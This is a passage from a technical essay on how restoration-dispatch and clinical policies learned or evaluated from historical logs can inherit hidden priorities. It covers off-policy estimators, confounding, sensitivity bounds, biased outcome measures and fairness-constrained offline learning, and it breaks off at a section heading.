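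Dispatchers' shifts are the closest match to the rotation of judges, because a line that fails at 3 a.m. may be handled by a different person than one that fails at 9 a.m. If the day dispatcher starts in A much more often than the night dispatcher for similar faults, even after the analyst allows for traffic and daylight, the damage is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison is weaker in a hurricane, when utilities call in extra staff and each shift inherits a queue from the last one. It also cannot reveal a preference that both dispatchers share. To detect a shared preference, the analyst needs a standard like the defendants' conduct, such as the number of customers reconnected per hour of work. If crews regularly made repairs in A that reconnected 100 customers an hour before repairs in B that would have reconnected 200, and neither served a hospital, the dispatchers were either mistaken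 or pursuing something else. As in Rambachan's test, the utility would have to state beforehand which other considerations could justify the order.

Close calls would show how strong a preference is. Suppose a free crew can go to either of two similar repairs, one in district A and one in district B. A dispatcher who values all customers equally will choose B whenever it has more customers without power. A dispatcher who counts each customer in A as one and a half will choose B only when it has at least 1.5 times as many. Their choices differ when B has between 1 and 1.5 times as many customers out as A. The original log has no such cases, because A always has twice as many reports.

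A smart meter rollout could be used to run the meter test for the three dispatchers. Utilities often install meters one area at a time, and if engineering convenience sets the schedule, the areas that get them early should otherwise resemble those that get them late. If crews began to reach neglected areas sooner only where meters had been installed, then a false belief about who had lost power probably caused the old delays.

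Inconsistency can also be useful. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that noisy human decisions create something like an experiment inside the training data. If a muddled instruction had caused the ten starts in B, they would be valuable evidence of what happens when a crew goes to B on an ordinary day, but they would be misleading if dispatchers chose B only when somebody phoned about a ventilator. The log would have to record the reason for each exception to distinguish these cases.

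Even with such records, there may be too few storms to tell a priority from a mistake. Each judge in Rambachan and Ludwig's test heard thousands of cases, while a dispatcher may work only a few hurricanes, and the decisions within each one share the same weather, damage and staff. Tossing a coin between equally valuable repairs would help with this too, because the utility would gain, a few decisions at a time, the random assignment that New York's courts got from their shift calendar.

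## Judging a new policy from an old log

A utility that tossed a coin between equally valuable repairs would gradually collect better records, but in the meantime it has to judge any new policy on the log it already has. Premise 3 of the inheritance argument is that the usual evaluation does not expose an inherited priority. Measuring how often a policy agrees with the dispatchers will not expose one, because a policy scores higher by copying them. Off-policy evaluation should do better because it estimates the outcomes a policy would produce, but those estimates can be badly wrong, and some of the errors favour the old order of repairs.

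### From logged outcomes to an estimate

The direct method fits a model to the log that predicts the outcome q(s, a) of each decision a in each situation s. It then averages the predictions for the decisions that the new policy π would make:

direct estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) × q(sᵢ, a)

Here n is the number of logged cases and sᵢ is the situation in case i. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) point out that an analyst usually fits the model without considering the new policy, so the model may be most accurate for decisions the new policy would never make.

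Importance sampling uses the logged outcomes yᵢ themselves and needs no model of them. It gives more weight to decisions that the new policy would make more often than the dispatchers did:

importance sampling estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ × yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The behaviour policy b is the one the dispatchers followed. For a policy that always starts in district B, each logged start in B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each start in A has a weight of zero. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

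The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted cases to correct them:

doubly robust estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) × q(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Suppose that starting in B leads to outages of 30 hours on average, but the model predicts 27. Suppose also that the analyst thinks dispatchers start in B 12.5% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The direct estimate is 27 hours. Importance sampling gives each start in B a weight of 8 instead of 10, so its estimate averages 24 hours. The doubly robust estimate averages 27 + 0.1 × 8 × (30 − 27) = 29.4 hours, much closer to the true average of 30 than the other two estimates.

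Dudík and colleagues show that the average error of the doubly robust estimate is the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the weights, here −3 × 0.2 = −0.6 hours. The estimate is therefore correct on average if either error is zero. If both are large, combining the methods can increase the error. An analyst who put the dispatchers' probability of starting in B at 4% would use a weight of 25, and the estimate would average 34.5 hours, further from the truth than the model alone.

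When a policy makes several decisions in a row, the weight of a logged sequence is the product of the weights for each step. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended the combined estimator to such sequences.

### Ten cases that each count ten times

The importance sampling estimate for "always B first" depends entirely on the ten cases in which crews started in B. Suppose the average outage across both districts lasts 20 hours after half the storms and 40 hours after the rest, and assume for now that this is unrelated to where crews start. The true average is then 30 hours for either order. Over 100 cases, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1.5 hours for "always A first" and 9.5 hours for "always B first".

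Most of the second error comes from chance variation in the number of starts in B. If dispatchers happened to start there 13 times instead of ten, an analyst using the correct probability of 10% would get an estimate of about 39 hours. Weighted importance sampling, or the doubly robust estimator with an accurate model, would reduce the standard error to about 3.2 hours, the lowest anyone can expect from ten cases.

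A common summary of this problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For "always B first" it is 10, as expected. It can shrink very quickly for sequences of choices. If a restoration involved five such choices, dispatchers would start in B all five times in about one restoration out of 100,000, and that restoration would have a weight of 100,000.

Medical evaluations already have this problem. Lee (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, tested policies on the records of 500 patients. For the main policy, the effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. Lee notes that this figure does not apply to fitted Q evaluation, a direct method that the paper also uses. That is fair, because a model can be fitted to single decisions about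 many different patients, whereas importance sampling relies on patients whose whole treatment resembles what the policy would have done. But the model's estimates must be accurate for treatments that clinicians rarely chose.

A larger log does not necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in stroke patients, but its 44,894 patients gave an effective sample size of 93.6. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

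The result also depends on how the analyst models the clinicians' behaviour. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) tried two models and reported results for only one, because the other gave low effective sample sizes. This is a practical choice, but a high effective sample size doesn't show that the model is correct. A model that pulled every probability towards the average would also make the weights more even, and so raise the effective sample size.

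Large weights can lead an analyst to choose the wrong policy even when the estimator is unbiased. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call a method of choosing between two policies fair if it picks the better one at least half the time. They built a chain of ten positions in which moving left earns 1 point and returns to the start, while moving right earns nothing until the last position, where it earns 10 points each time. Each record in the log came from a policy that moved left or right at random for 200 steps. About 60% of the time, importance sampling with 1,000 such records ranked a policy that nearly always moved left above a much better one that nearly always moved right. Weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. Random movement rarely reaches the end of the chain, so the log contained little evidence of the larger reward.

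In another of their examples, some records had two steps and others had 80. One policy did well in the long records and earned 39.5 points on average, while the other did well in the short ones and earned 1.4. The typical importance sampling estimate was 0.01 for the first policy and 0.98 for the second. Long records hardly ever match a new policy at every step, so nearly all of them got tiny weights. A utility's evaluation of storm policies could likewise depend mostly on small storms that crews handled in a few decisions.

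Doroudi and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a fair choice:

w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂ ≤ |difference in value| × √(2n / ln 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest weights for the two policies and V₁ and V₂ are the largest values they could have. Applied to the two orders of repair, with outages of at most 40 hours and a true difference of 5 hours, the condition requires about 2,740 cases. It is a cautious bound, so fewer might be enough, but it only guarantees doing no worse than a coin toss.

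If crews had never started in B, importance sampling would give "always B first" an average outage of zero hours, because no case in the log would count. Weighted importance sampling would divide zero by zero. The direct method would still produce a plausible number, based only on the assumptions built into its model about B, and the doubly robust estimator would give the same number because it would have no cases to correct it with.

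### Random doses that appear to beat doctors

Different estimators can rank the same policies in quite different orders. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reassessed policies for treating sepsis with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They compared ten policies in 17,550 evaluations, using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients. Four policies came from reinforcement learning, and one imitated the doctors. The other five were deliberately naive, such as one that chose doses at random.

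The table shows some of their results for a reward based on a hospital early-warning score. Figures closer to zero are better, and the doctors' own decisions averaged −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum dose of both drugs for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Neither drug for anyone | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Clone of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
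| DQN (reinforcement learning) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL (reinforcement learning) | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Weighted importance sampling ranks random doses above the doctors' decisions. The doubly robust estimator ranks every policy above the doctors' decisions, and it ranks giving every patient the maximum dose second out of ten. The estimates are far more likely to be wrong than these policies are to be good.

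Luo and colleagues found that their model of the doctors made its largest errors on treatments to which it assigned low probability, and those treatments also get the largest weights. Recalibrating the model's probabilities made the largest weights even larger. The best policy also changed with the reward. DQN came first most often with the early-warning reward, and CQL came first most often with a reward based only on survival. With a reward based on organ failure, the clone did better than all four reinforcement learning policies.

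These results are hard to reconcile with the common assumption, noted by Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, that the doubly robust estimator outperforms the alternatives. Dudík and colleagues had found that it gave more accurate estimates on nine public datasets. In those tests, however, a computer had chosen each decision at random with known probabilities, so one of the two possible errors was zero by design. Nobody knows the probabilities behind a doctor's or dispatcher's decisions, so although the theory is correct, its main condition may not hold in a hospital.

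Luo and colleagues recommend including naive policies in every evaluation, which takes almost no extra work. A utility could do the same by evaluating a random order of repairs. If the random order appeared much faster than the dispatchers' order, the utility should suspect an error in the estimator before it suspects poor decisions by its dispatchers.

### When nobody recorded how bad the storm was

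Now suppose storm severity does affect where crews start. Half the storms are mild and half are severe, and the log does not record which. Crews start in B after 18% of mild storms and 2% of severe ones, which is still 10% overall. As before, outages average 20 hours after a mild storm and 40 after a severe one, whatever the order.

| | Mild storms | Severe storms | Average outage |
|---|---|---|---|
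| Crew starts in A | 41 | 49 | 30.9 hours |
| Crew starts in B | 9 | 1 | 22 hours |
| All cases | 50 | 50 | 30 hours |

The estimate is 22 hours for "always B first" and 30.9 hours for "always A first", but the true figure is 30 hours for both. A utility that trusted these estimates would expect going to B first to shorten outages by almost nine hours, but it would gain nothing. More cases in the same proportions would make the utility more confident without correcting the error.

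Here the error happens to make the dispatchers' habit look worse than it is. If crews had gone to B first after 2% of mild storms and 18% of severe ones, the estimates would be 38 hours for B first and 29.1 hours for A first, and the preference for A would seem justified.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes this mismatch. The dispatchers responded to something missing from the log, so the new policy cannot respond to it. The average outcome among past starts in B therefore differs from the average that would result if the policy sent every crew there.

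Comparing estimators does not solve the problem. Disagreement was a useful warning in the stroke study, where the doubly robust and direct estimates differed by 0.055, well above the 0.02 that the researchers allowed. The difference fell to 0.007 after they adjusted the reward for confounding. But in the storm example, the direct method, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator all give exactly 22 hours, because all three assume that the log contains everything relevant. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) rightly says that agreement between estimators does not justify ignoring the assumptions they share.

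Recording the severity would correct the bias but would make coverage worse. Each start in B after a mild storm would have a weight of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, and the one after a severe storm would have a weight of 50. The estimate would be (9 × 5.6 × 20 + 1 × 50 × 40) / 100, or about 30 hours, which is correct. But half the total weight would come from one storm, and the effective sample size would fall from 10 to 3.6.

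Small influences can also build up over a sequence of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a hidden factor determines whether the outcome is good or bad, with equal chance, and the decisions have no effect. If the factor doubles the odds of choosing one of two actions, people choose that action 59% of the time when the outcome will be good and 41% when it will be bad. A policy that always takes the action then appears to succeed 59% of the time with one decision and 97% of the time with ten, although the true rate is 50% in both cases.

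Another possible solution is to find something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision, which economists call an instrumental variable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a system could learn from the log that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs also change ticket prices, but not how many people want to fly, so price changes due to fuel show how price really affects sales. For a utility, the instrument might be routine maintenance that left a crew near B the evening before a storm. The instrument would be invalid if the crew was there because B's lines were already failing.

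### How strong the unlogged factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis estimates how wrong the answer could be if an unlogged factor had a given amount of influence. Namkoong and colleagues measure the influence with a number Γ of at least 1. For any two decisions a and a′, and any two values u and u′ of the factor, they assume that

[ b(a | s, u) / b(a′ | s, u) ] / [ b(a | s, u′) / b(a′ | s, u′) ] ≤ Γ

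The factor can multiply the odds of one decision over another by at most Γ, so it has no influence if Γ is 1. In the storm example, the odds of starting in B are 0.18/0.82 after a mild storm and 0.02/0.98 after a severe one, so the true value of Γ is about 10.8.

An analyst who doesn't know this can still calculate bounds. Of the ten logged starts in B, nine led to 20-hour outages and one to a 40-hour outage, an average of 22 hours. The analyst needs to know what would have happened in the other 90 cases if crews had started in B. If Γ = 1, the odds of a long outage in those cases would be 1 to 9, the same as in the ten logged starts. If Γ = 5, the odds could be as high as 5 to 9, which gives an average of 27.1 hours. The upper bound for "always B first" is then 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 27.1 = 26.6 hours. The other bounds are calculated the same way.

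| Assumed Γ | Always B first | Always A first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 hours | 30.9 hours |
| 2 | 21.1 to 23.5 | 30.5 to 31.2 |
| 5 | 20.6 to 26.6 | 30.2 to 31.5 |
| 10.8 | 20.4 to 30.0 | 30.0 to 31.7 |

The two ranges meet only when Γ reaches 10.8, a value statisticians call the design sensitivity of the conclusion that starting in B is faster. The conclusion is false despite this high value, and an analyst who considered 5 the highest plausible value would have accepted it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* calls an estimate trustworthy when the range is narrow, but that is true only if the assumed influence is at least as strong as the real one. The table also leaves out chance errors, which are large with only ten starts in B.

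The right value of Γ cannot be determined from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), which uses a closely related measure, leaves the choice to policymakers' beliefs about how much the log omits, but suggests comparing the result with bounds from another method where credible ones exist. Researchers disagree about whether the number needs a concrete meaning. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026), some think it is enough that the basic assumption may be false for some reason, while the economist James Heckman argued that interpretable models would have more influence. Heckman's view seems right for a utility, because a regulator cannot judge in the abstract whether a value of 10.8 is plausible. But dispatchers could say how much a flooded road changes their choice, and the utility could measure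 how much recorded factors such as wind change it.

The analysis is most useful when an unlogged factor affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues tested this in a simulation of sepsis treatment where hidden illnesses influenced whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival, but not later treatment. With a true Γ of 5, their method showed that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound stopped being informative at 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, standard evaluation rated the worse of two treatment plans higher, although Γ was only 2. The new bounds showed that the apparent advantage could be due entirely to the unlogged factor.

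A storm restoration is harder to evaluate from a log, because dispatchers keep hearing unrecorded news about roads and damage. Namkoong and colleagues consider evaluation almost always unreliable when such unrecorded factors can affect every decision.

In *Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid setting the strength of unlogged factors directly. Their method assumes that these factors work similarly for defendants with similar predicted risk. To test it, they used 165,000 real bail cases to create artificial versions in which they knew what each defendant would do under either decision. They then hid most of the defendants' characteristics from the method, leaving only age in the hardest version. The method's ranges included the true results in all three versions they tested. This is encouraging, but they could hide only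 characteristics that the court had recorded, and a remark that a judge heard in the courtroom might have more influence than any of these. Jung and colleagues also warn that the method depends on its assumptions suiting the application.

### A measure that favours the old order

Evaluation can also fail when the log has plenty of cases and no unlogged factor affected the decisions. Suppose the utility tosses a coin after every storm to decide where the crew starts, but counts only customers who report an outage. It then records 640 customer-days for every start in A and 800 for every start in B. All the estimators give the same result, with no error due to chance. Sensitivity analysis has nothing to correct, because a coin toss makes Γ equal to 1. But the true total is 1,200 customer-days whether the crew starts in A or B. Because the measure makes starting in A look 20% better, a policy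 that had learned to favour A would pass the evaluation.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this in American health care. Hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. By industry estimates, programs of this kind were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted their future medical costs, which are much easier to measure.

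Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program looked unbiased when judged by cost. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the program was badly biased when judged by illness. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients had cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, because they had received less care. Removing race from the program's inputs could not have corrected this bias, because the program did not use race.

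Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected automatically, but 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until need was equal at the cut-off. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

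A check against the recorded outcome could not have found the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a reliable measure. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. They then trained new models on the hospital's data to predict different targets. The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions, although both models were reasonably accurate on either target.

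*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how a biased measure also affects which inputs are worth including. For example, a utility could better predict the outage reports in its log by adding the number of customers who have its mobile app, but crews would then be even more likely to start where people report their outages.

The utility can easily correct the counts for the two districts if it knows what share of customers report. Dividing 320 by 0.8 and 160 by 0.4 gives 400 in each district. The utility has to get the reporting rates from outside the log, from smart meters or a survey.

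### Results for each district

Even an accurate total would not reveal a preference for A, because the total is the same for both orders. The evaluation therefore has to estimate the wait in each district separately. This is probably the most important change a utility could make to a standard evaluation, and it only requires the log to record the district.

Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. If the utility wanted to know how "always B first" affected customers with home oxygen, and only one storm in five involved any, it would have about two relevant cases. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that when a policy and a log have little in common, a good result for a subgroup may rest on very little evidence. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) finds that ranking groups only by their estimated benefit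 can lead to unstable decisions, because a large estimate may be noise. Luo and colleagues found one group of sepsis patients for whom CQL beat the clone of the doctors on nearly every measure, and suggest that reinforcement learning may suit some patients particularly well. The result could also be due to chance, because they looked at 12 subgroups and some policy was likely to stand out in at least one of them.

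*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (2025) is more cautious. It reports average results by age, sex and race, with a margin of error for each, and describes its tests as auditing rather than confirmation. Results were worse for men than for women, but the researchers had counted everyone of unknown sex as male, which could explain some of the difference.

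### Which check finds which error

A utility could run all of the following checks without sending out a crew.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size and largest weight | Too few relevant cases | Unlogged factors and biased measures |
| Estimates for a random order of repairs | An estimator that rates poor policies highly | Errors that raise or lower every estimate equally |
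| Several estimators compared | Mistakes in one of the models | Assumptions they all share |
| Sensitivity analysis | Conclusions that a weak unlogged factor could overturn | Whether such a factor exists |
| Reports compared with meter readings | A measure that undercounts one district | Why crews chose a district |
| Waits in each district | A gap between the districts | Whether the damage was comparable |

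The utility could also compare something the crew's choice cannot have affected, such as the number of customers without power before anyone set out. If that number was much lower in the storms where crews started in B, those storms were probably milder, even if nobody recorded their severity.

An old log can be enough if it contains many examples of both orders, the outcome measure is sound, and only an implausibly strong unlogged factor could change the result. A trial is necessary if crews have never started in B, or if the ranges for the two policies overlap at a value of Γ that dispatchers consider realistic. In the trial, the utility would toss a coin to choose the order when it has no good reason to prefer either.

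A trial would also need fewer cases. If the order changed the average outage by 5 hours, and outages otherwise varied as they do in this example, about 125 cases assigned by coin toss would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the dispatchers' 90–10 split, the utility would need about 350, even if severity had no influence on where crews went. Repairs after the same storm are not independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Before the trial, the utility would also have to switch from counting reports to counting customers without power. Otherwise, the trial would still appear to show that crews should start in A.

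## Training restoration policies with a declared priority

Counting customers instead of reports would remove one priority that nobody chose. A utility could go further by writing down how it wants to balance fast restoration against equal waits, then training a policy to follow that priority rather than copy its dispatchers. Even if the priority was a bad one, people could then argue about it. Jiang and colleagues tested this approach on records from Tallahassee, Florida.

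### Repair requests in Tallahassee

The city provided household records of repair requests and electricity use for 2018, when Hurricane Michael caused widespread outages there. About 40% of the outages ended within two days, but more than 12% of residents waited over four days. Officials could not see in real time who had lost power, so they often relied on the number of requests. Regions that sent ten requests or fewer had outages 34.19% longer than regions that sent more. Income and outage length had a correlation of −0.61, so poorer regions tended to wait longer.

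Jiang and colleagues conclude that the city's method puts poorer communities at a disadvantage. Their interviews support this better than the correlation alone, because the officials described the rule themselves. But neither figure adjusts for damage. A region may also send few requests because few people live there, in which case the usual rule of reconnecting the most customers first would also put it late. The officials seem closest to the rule-follower among the three dispatchers, since they knew their rule but may not have known how it affected poorer regions.

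### Why thin records make a region look risky

A policy that ignored request counts would still need to predict how long each repair will take, because starting with short jobs reduces the total wait. It would base these predictions on past repairs, and regions that send fewer requests have fewer repairs on record.

Suppose repairs average 24 hours in both districts, with a standard deviation of 8 hours, and the utility has 64 records from A and 16 from B. The standard error of the average is 8/√64 = 1 hour for A and 8/√16 = 2 hours for B. A cautious learner that adds two standard errors to each average will estimate 26 hours for A and 28 for B, so it will rank the repair in A as shorter and always start there.

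Jiang and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to favour regions with predictable repairs, which is the pessimism of offline learners applied to repair times. They rely on earlier work for this and did not test it in Tallahassee. Repair times varied much more in some regions than in others, and more records would not remove all the uncertainty. A region where crews find a blown fuse one day and a fallen tree the next will stay hard to predict.

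Their system therefore predicts a range for each repair. A program first estimates the 5th and 95th percentiles from past repairs. A second set of past repairs then shows how far these ranges miss. For a repair that took y hours, the miss is

E = max(lower limit − y, y − upper limit)

which is positive if y falls outside the range. The standard method sorts the misses from all n repairs, takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and widens every range by that amount. About 90% of future repairs should then fall within their ranges.

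That 90% applies to the city as a whole. Suppose 90 of 100 past repairs were in richer regions and ten were in poorer ones, and the ten largest misses were all in the poorer regions. Ranges based on the 91st smallest miss would cover all 90 repairs in the richer regions but only one of the ten in the poorer regions. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by calculating a separate correction for low-, middle- and high-income regions. For a group of ten repairs, the formula gives the tenth and largest miss, so the ranges cover all ten.

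In their tests, all three groups reached the 90% target, and the ranges for low-income regions were 11.4% narrower than with the standard method. Better coverage usually requires wider ranges, so part of the gain probably comes from using the income group in the predictions. Each group's separate correction also needs at least nine past repairs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Three income groups across a whole city will easily have that many, but smaller groups that a utility wanted to protect might not.

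### A limit on the gap between income groups

The second part of the system chooses the order of repairs. Its reward is the negative of the average outage across regions, and a limit, d, applies to the largest Wasserstein distance between the outage lengths of any two income groups. This distance is the average amount by which one group's outages would have to change to match the other's. In the two-district log, 90% of customers in A wait one day and 10% wait two, while in B the shares are reversed. Matching them means moving 80% of one district's customers by a day, so the distance is 0.8 days. The distance can be above zero even when two groups have the same average outage. If everyone in one group waits three days, while half of another group wait one day and half wait five, the distance is two days.

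Training enforces the limit with a multiplier λ. The learner maximizes

reward − λ × (distance − d)

and λ rises while the distance is above d and falls while it is below. The designers choose the gap they will accept, and training finds the penalty needed to achieve it. A fixed bonus for poorer regions would be harder to set. In the two-district example, an offline learner with a KL penalty needs a bonus of about 2.2β for B before it splits its starts evenly, so the designers would have to know how β works. With a limit on the gap, λ would rise until it cancelled the pull of the log, whatever the value of β.

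Jiang and colleagues trained their learner in a simulator, not to match the city's repair order, so they had no bias towards that order to correct. In the simulation, one repair team travelled between 55 census tracts, with repair times drawn from past records. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| How the order was chosen | Average outage | Largest gap between income groups |
|---|---|---|
| The city's actual order | 57.5 hours | 17.3 hours |
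| Nearest region first | 53.3 hours | 16.4 hours |
| Least total travel and repair time | 49.3 hours | 11.4 hours |
| ROPU, a learner with no limit on the gap | 47.5 hours | 10.1 hours |
| The new system | 45.8 hours | 8.7 hours |

The new system reduced the average outage by 3.60% and the gap by 14.19% compared with ROPU, the best alternative. It reduced them by 20.44% and 49.87%, respectively, compared with the city's actual order.

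Most of the improvement in equality did not depend on a declared priority. ROPU was not instructed to treat income groups alike, yet it narrowed the gap by 7.2 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for the new system. In this simulation, abandoning the city's order mattered much more than adding a fairness limit. The new system also missed its target, since the limit on the gap, d, was 8 hours and the average gap was 8.7. A utility would have to check the results against the limit, because using it in training does not guarantee that the policy will meet it.

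The simulation leaves out much of what makes restoration difficult. Real utilities send out many crews, and they must repair a substation before the neighbourhoods it supplies. The reward gives no priority to hospitals. It also averages over regions, not customers, so a tract with 500 homes counts as much as one with 3,000. The system cannot send the team to regions that are too far away, which could delay repairs in remote areas. If a utility adopted these settings without noticing their effects, they could become new hidden objectives. The limit would not restrict these effects unless they happened to differ by income.

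### Equal waits without past decisions

*Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (Dehghani, Salimi and Nazaripouya, 2026) derives a dispatch policy from geometry and queueing theory, so the policy does not copy dispatchers' decisions. The paper calls a policy spatially unbiased if the expected wait is the same wherever a fault occurs.

Their method first divides the territory into one area per crew, so that each area should have the same number of faults. Assigning each place to the nearest crew would not achieve this where faults cluster. Instead, each crew i has a position gᵢ and an adjustable weight wᵢ, and a place x belongs to the crew with the smallest value of

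(distance from x to gᵢ)² − wᵢ

Raising a crew's weight enlarges its area. Some set of weights always gives equal shares, and neighbouring crews can find it by repeatedly adjusting their shared borders. Within its area, each crew plans the shortest route through all known faults, repairs those on a randomly chosen section of the route, and then replans to include new faults.

In simulations with five crews under heavy load, waits ranged from 3.99 to 4.55 hours when areas depended on distance (a spread of about 33 minutes) and from 4.19 to 4.43 hours with equal shares (about 14 minutes). With equal shares, the busiest crew had 95 faults instead of 116, and unserved demand after 30 days was about 2% instead of 12%. The standard deviations Dehghani and colleagues report are too large to fit the ranges, so the ranges are better evidence.

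The theory guarantees equal waits only if the areas have equal shares of both the expected faults and the square root of fault density, which affects travel time. The simulation spread faults evenly over the territory, which makes the two conditions the same and so easier to meet. It therefore did not test how the method performs where faults cluster, and clustering was the reason for replacing the nearest-crew rule.

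A policy like this can still inherit a bias from the records, because its expected fault counts come from the utility's history. Suppose A and B each had 200 faults, but B's depot kept paper files and only 100 of its faults reached the database. With three crews, the method would give two to A and one to B. Each crew in A would then have half as many faults to repair as the crew in B, although the calculated shares would be equal.

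### Several definitions of a fair policy

Even with accurate records, people can disagree about what a fair policy is. Suppose again that the repair takes one day in A and 2.6 days in B, with 400 customers out in each. The table shows what four priorities would mean.

| Declared priority | Crew starts in A | Average wait in A | Average wait in B | Customer-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest customer-days | 100% | 1 day | 3.6 days | 1,840 |
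| Equal chance of going first | 50% | 2.3 days | 3.1 days | 2,160 |
| Equal average waits | 28% | 2.9 days | 2.9 days | 2,302 |
| Each customer in B counts as three | 0% | 3.6 days | 2.6 days | 2,480 |

Equalizing the waits shortens the wait for customers in B by 0.7 days and lengthens it for customers in A by 1.9 days. Giving customers in B more weight has no effect until each counts as much as at least 2.6 customers in A. That threshold is the ratio of the two repair times, and reaching it completely reverses the repair order.

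*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) defines three similar standards for policies learned from a log that may reflect discrimination. Under action fairness, decisions must be independent of group membership and of anything that reveals it. Under envy-free fairness, the average benefit may differ between groups by no more than a set amount. Under max-min fairness, the policy makes the benefit to the worst-off group as large as possible.

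In a simulation of lending, the unrestricted policy gave the two groups average benefits of 0.74 and 1.46. Action fairness, which made the policy ignore group membership, reduced the first figure to 0.01 because that group needed different decisions. The second stayed almost unchanged at 1.45. Adding max-min fairness brought both groups to 0.73, which left the worse-off group no better off than under the unrestricted policy and halved the other group's benefit.

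This is because the unrestricted policy could choose the best action for each group separately, so the worse-off group was already getting as much as it could. Frauen and colleagues prove that this holds in general when a policy may use group membership. Their proof does not apply to dispatch, where two districts compete for one crew and B can gain only if A waits. Their method also requires a log with good coverage and no unlogged factors.

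Training can create a gap between groups even when the logged decisions favored neither. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, using student records for which they made the logged decisions random. Maximizing average reward alone increased the gap between students with more and less educated parents from 2 percentage points to 14. Their remedy limits the difference in average reward between groups, much like the limit in Tallahassee. They also applied it to reminders for collecting prescriptions, using 320,120 records.

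| Policy for timing reminders | Success rate, women | Success rate, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions | 73% | 69% | 4 points |
| Highest average reward | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| With a limit on the gap | 79% | 75% | 4 points |

Women lost one point and men gained two, but both groups still did better than in the log. The tradeoff was much better than in the lending example, probably because reminders are not scarce, so a well-timed message to one patient takes nothing from another.

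Some methods apply fairness rules to a step before the final decision. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, studied which patients a health programme should contact and how. They predicted each patient's risk of harm and trained the policy only on situations below a risk threshold. Each group's threshold was set either to equalise the share of situations counted as safe across groups or to limit the rate of harm among those situations.

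When the share of situations counted as safe was equalized, it was between 87.5% and 88.1% in every racial group. But the estimated value of the policy was practically the same as that of a policy that copies past decisions. Equalizing the shares also did not equalize the estimated results, which were −0.123 for Black patients and −0.199 for Hispanic patients, where lower figures mean more harm. Basu and colleagues say that the method cannot repair bias in the underlying data. Groups with fewer than 200 calibration records still use the shared threshold.

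### Choosing which reasons may count

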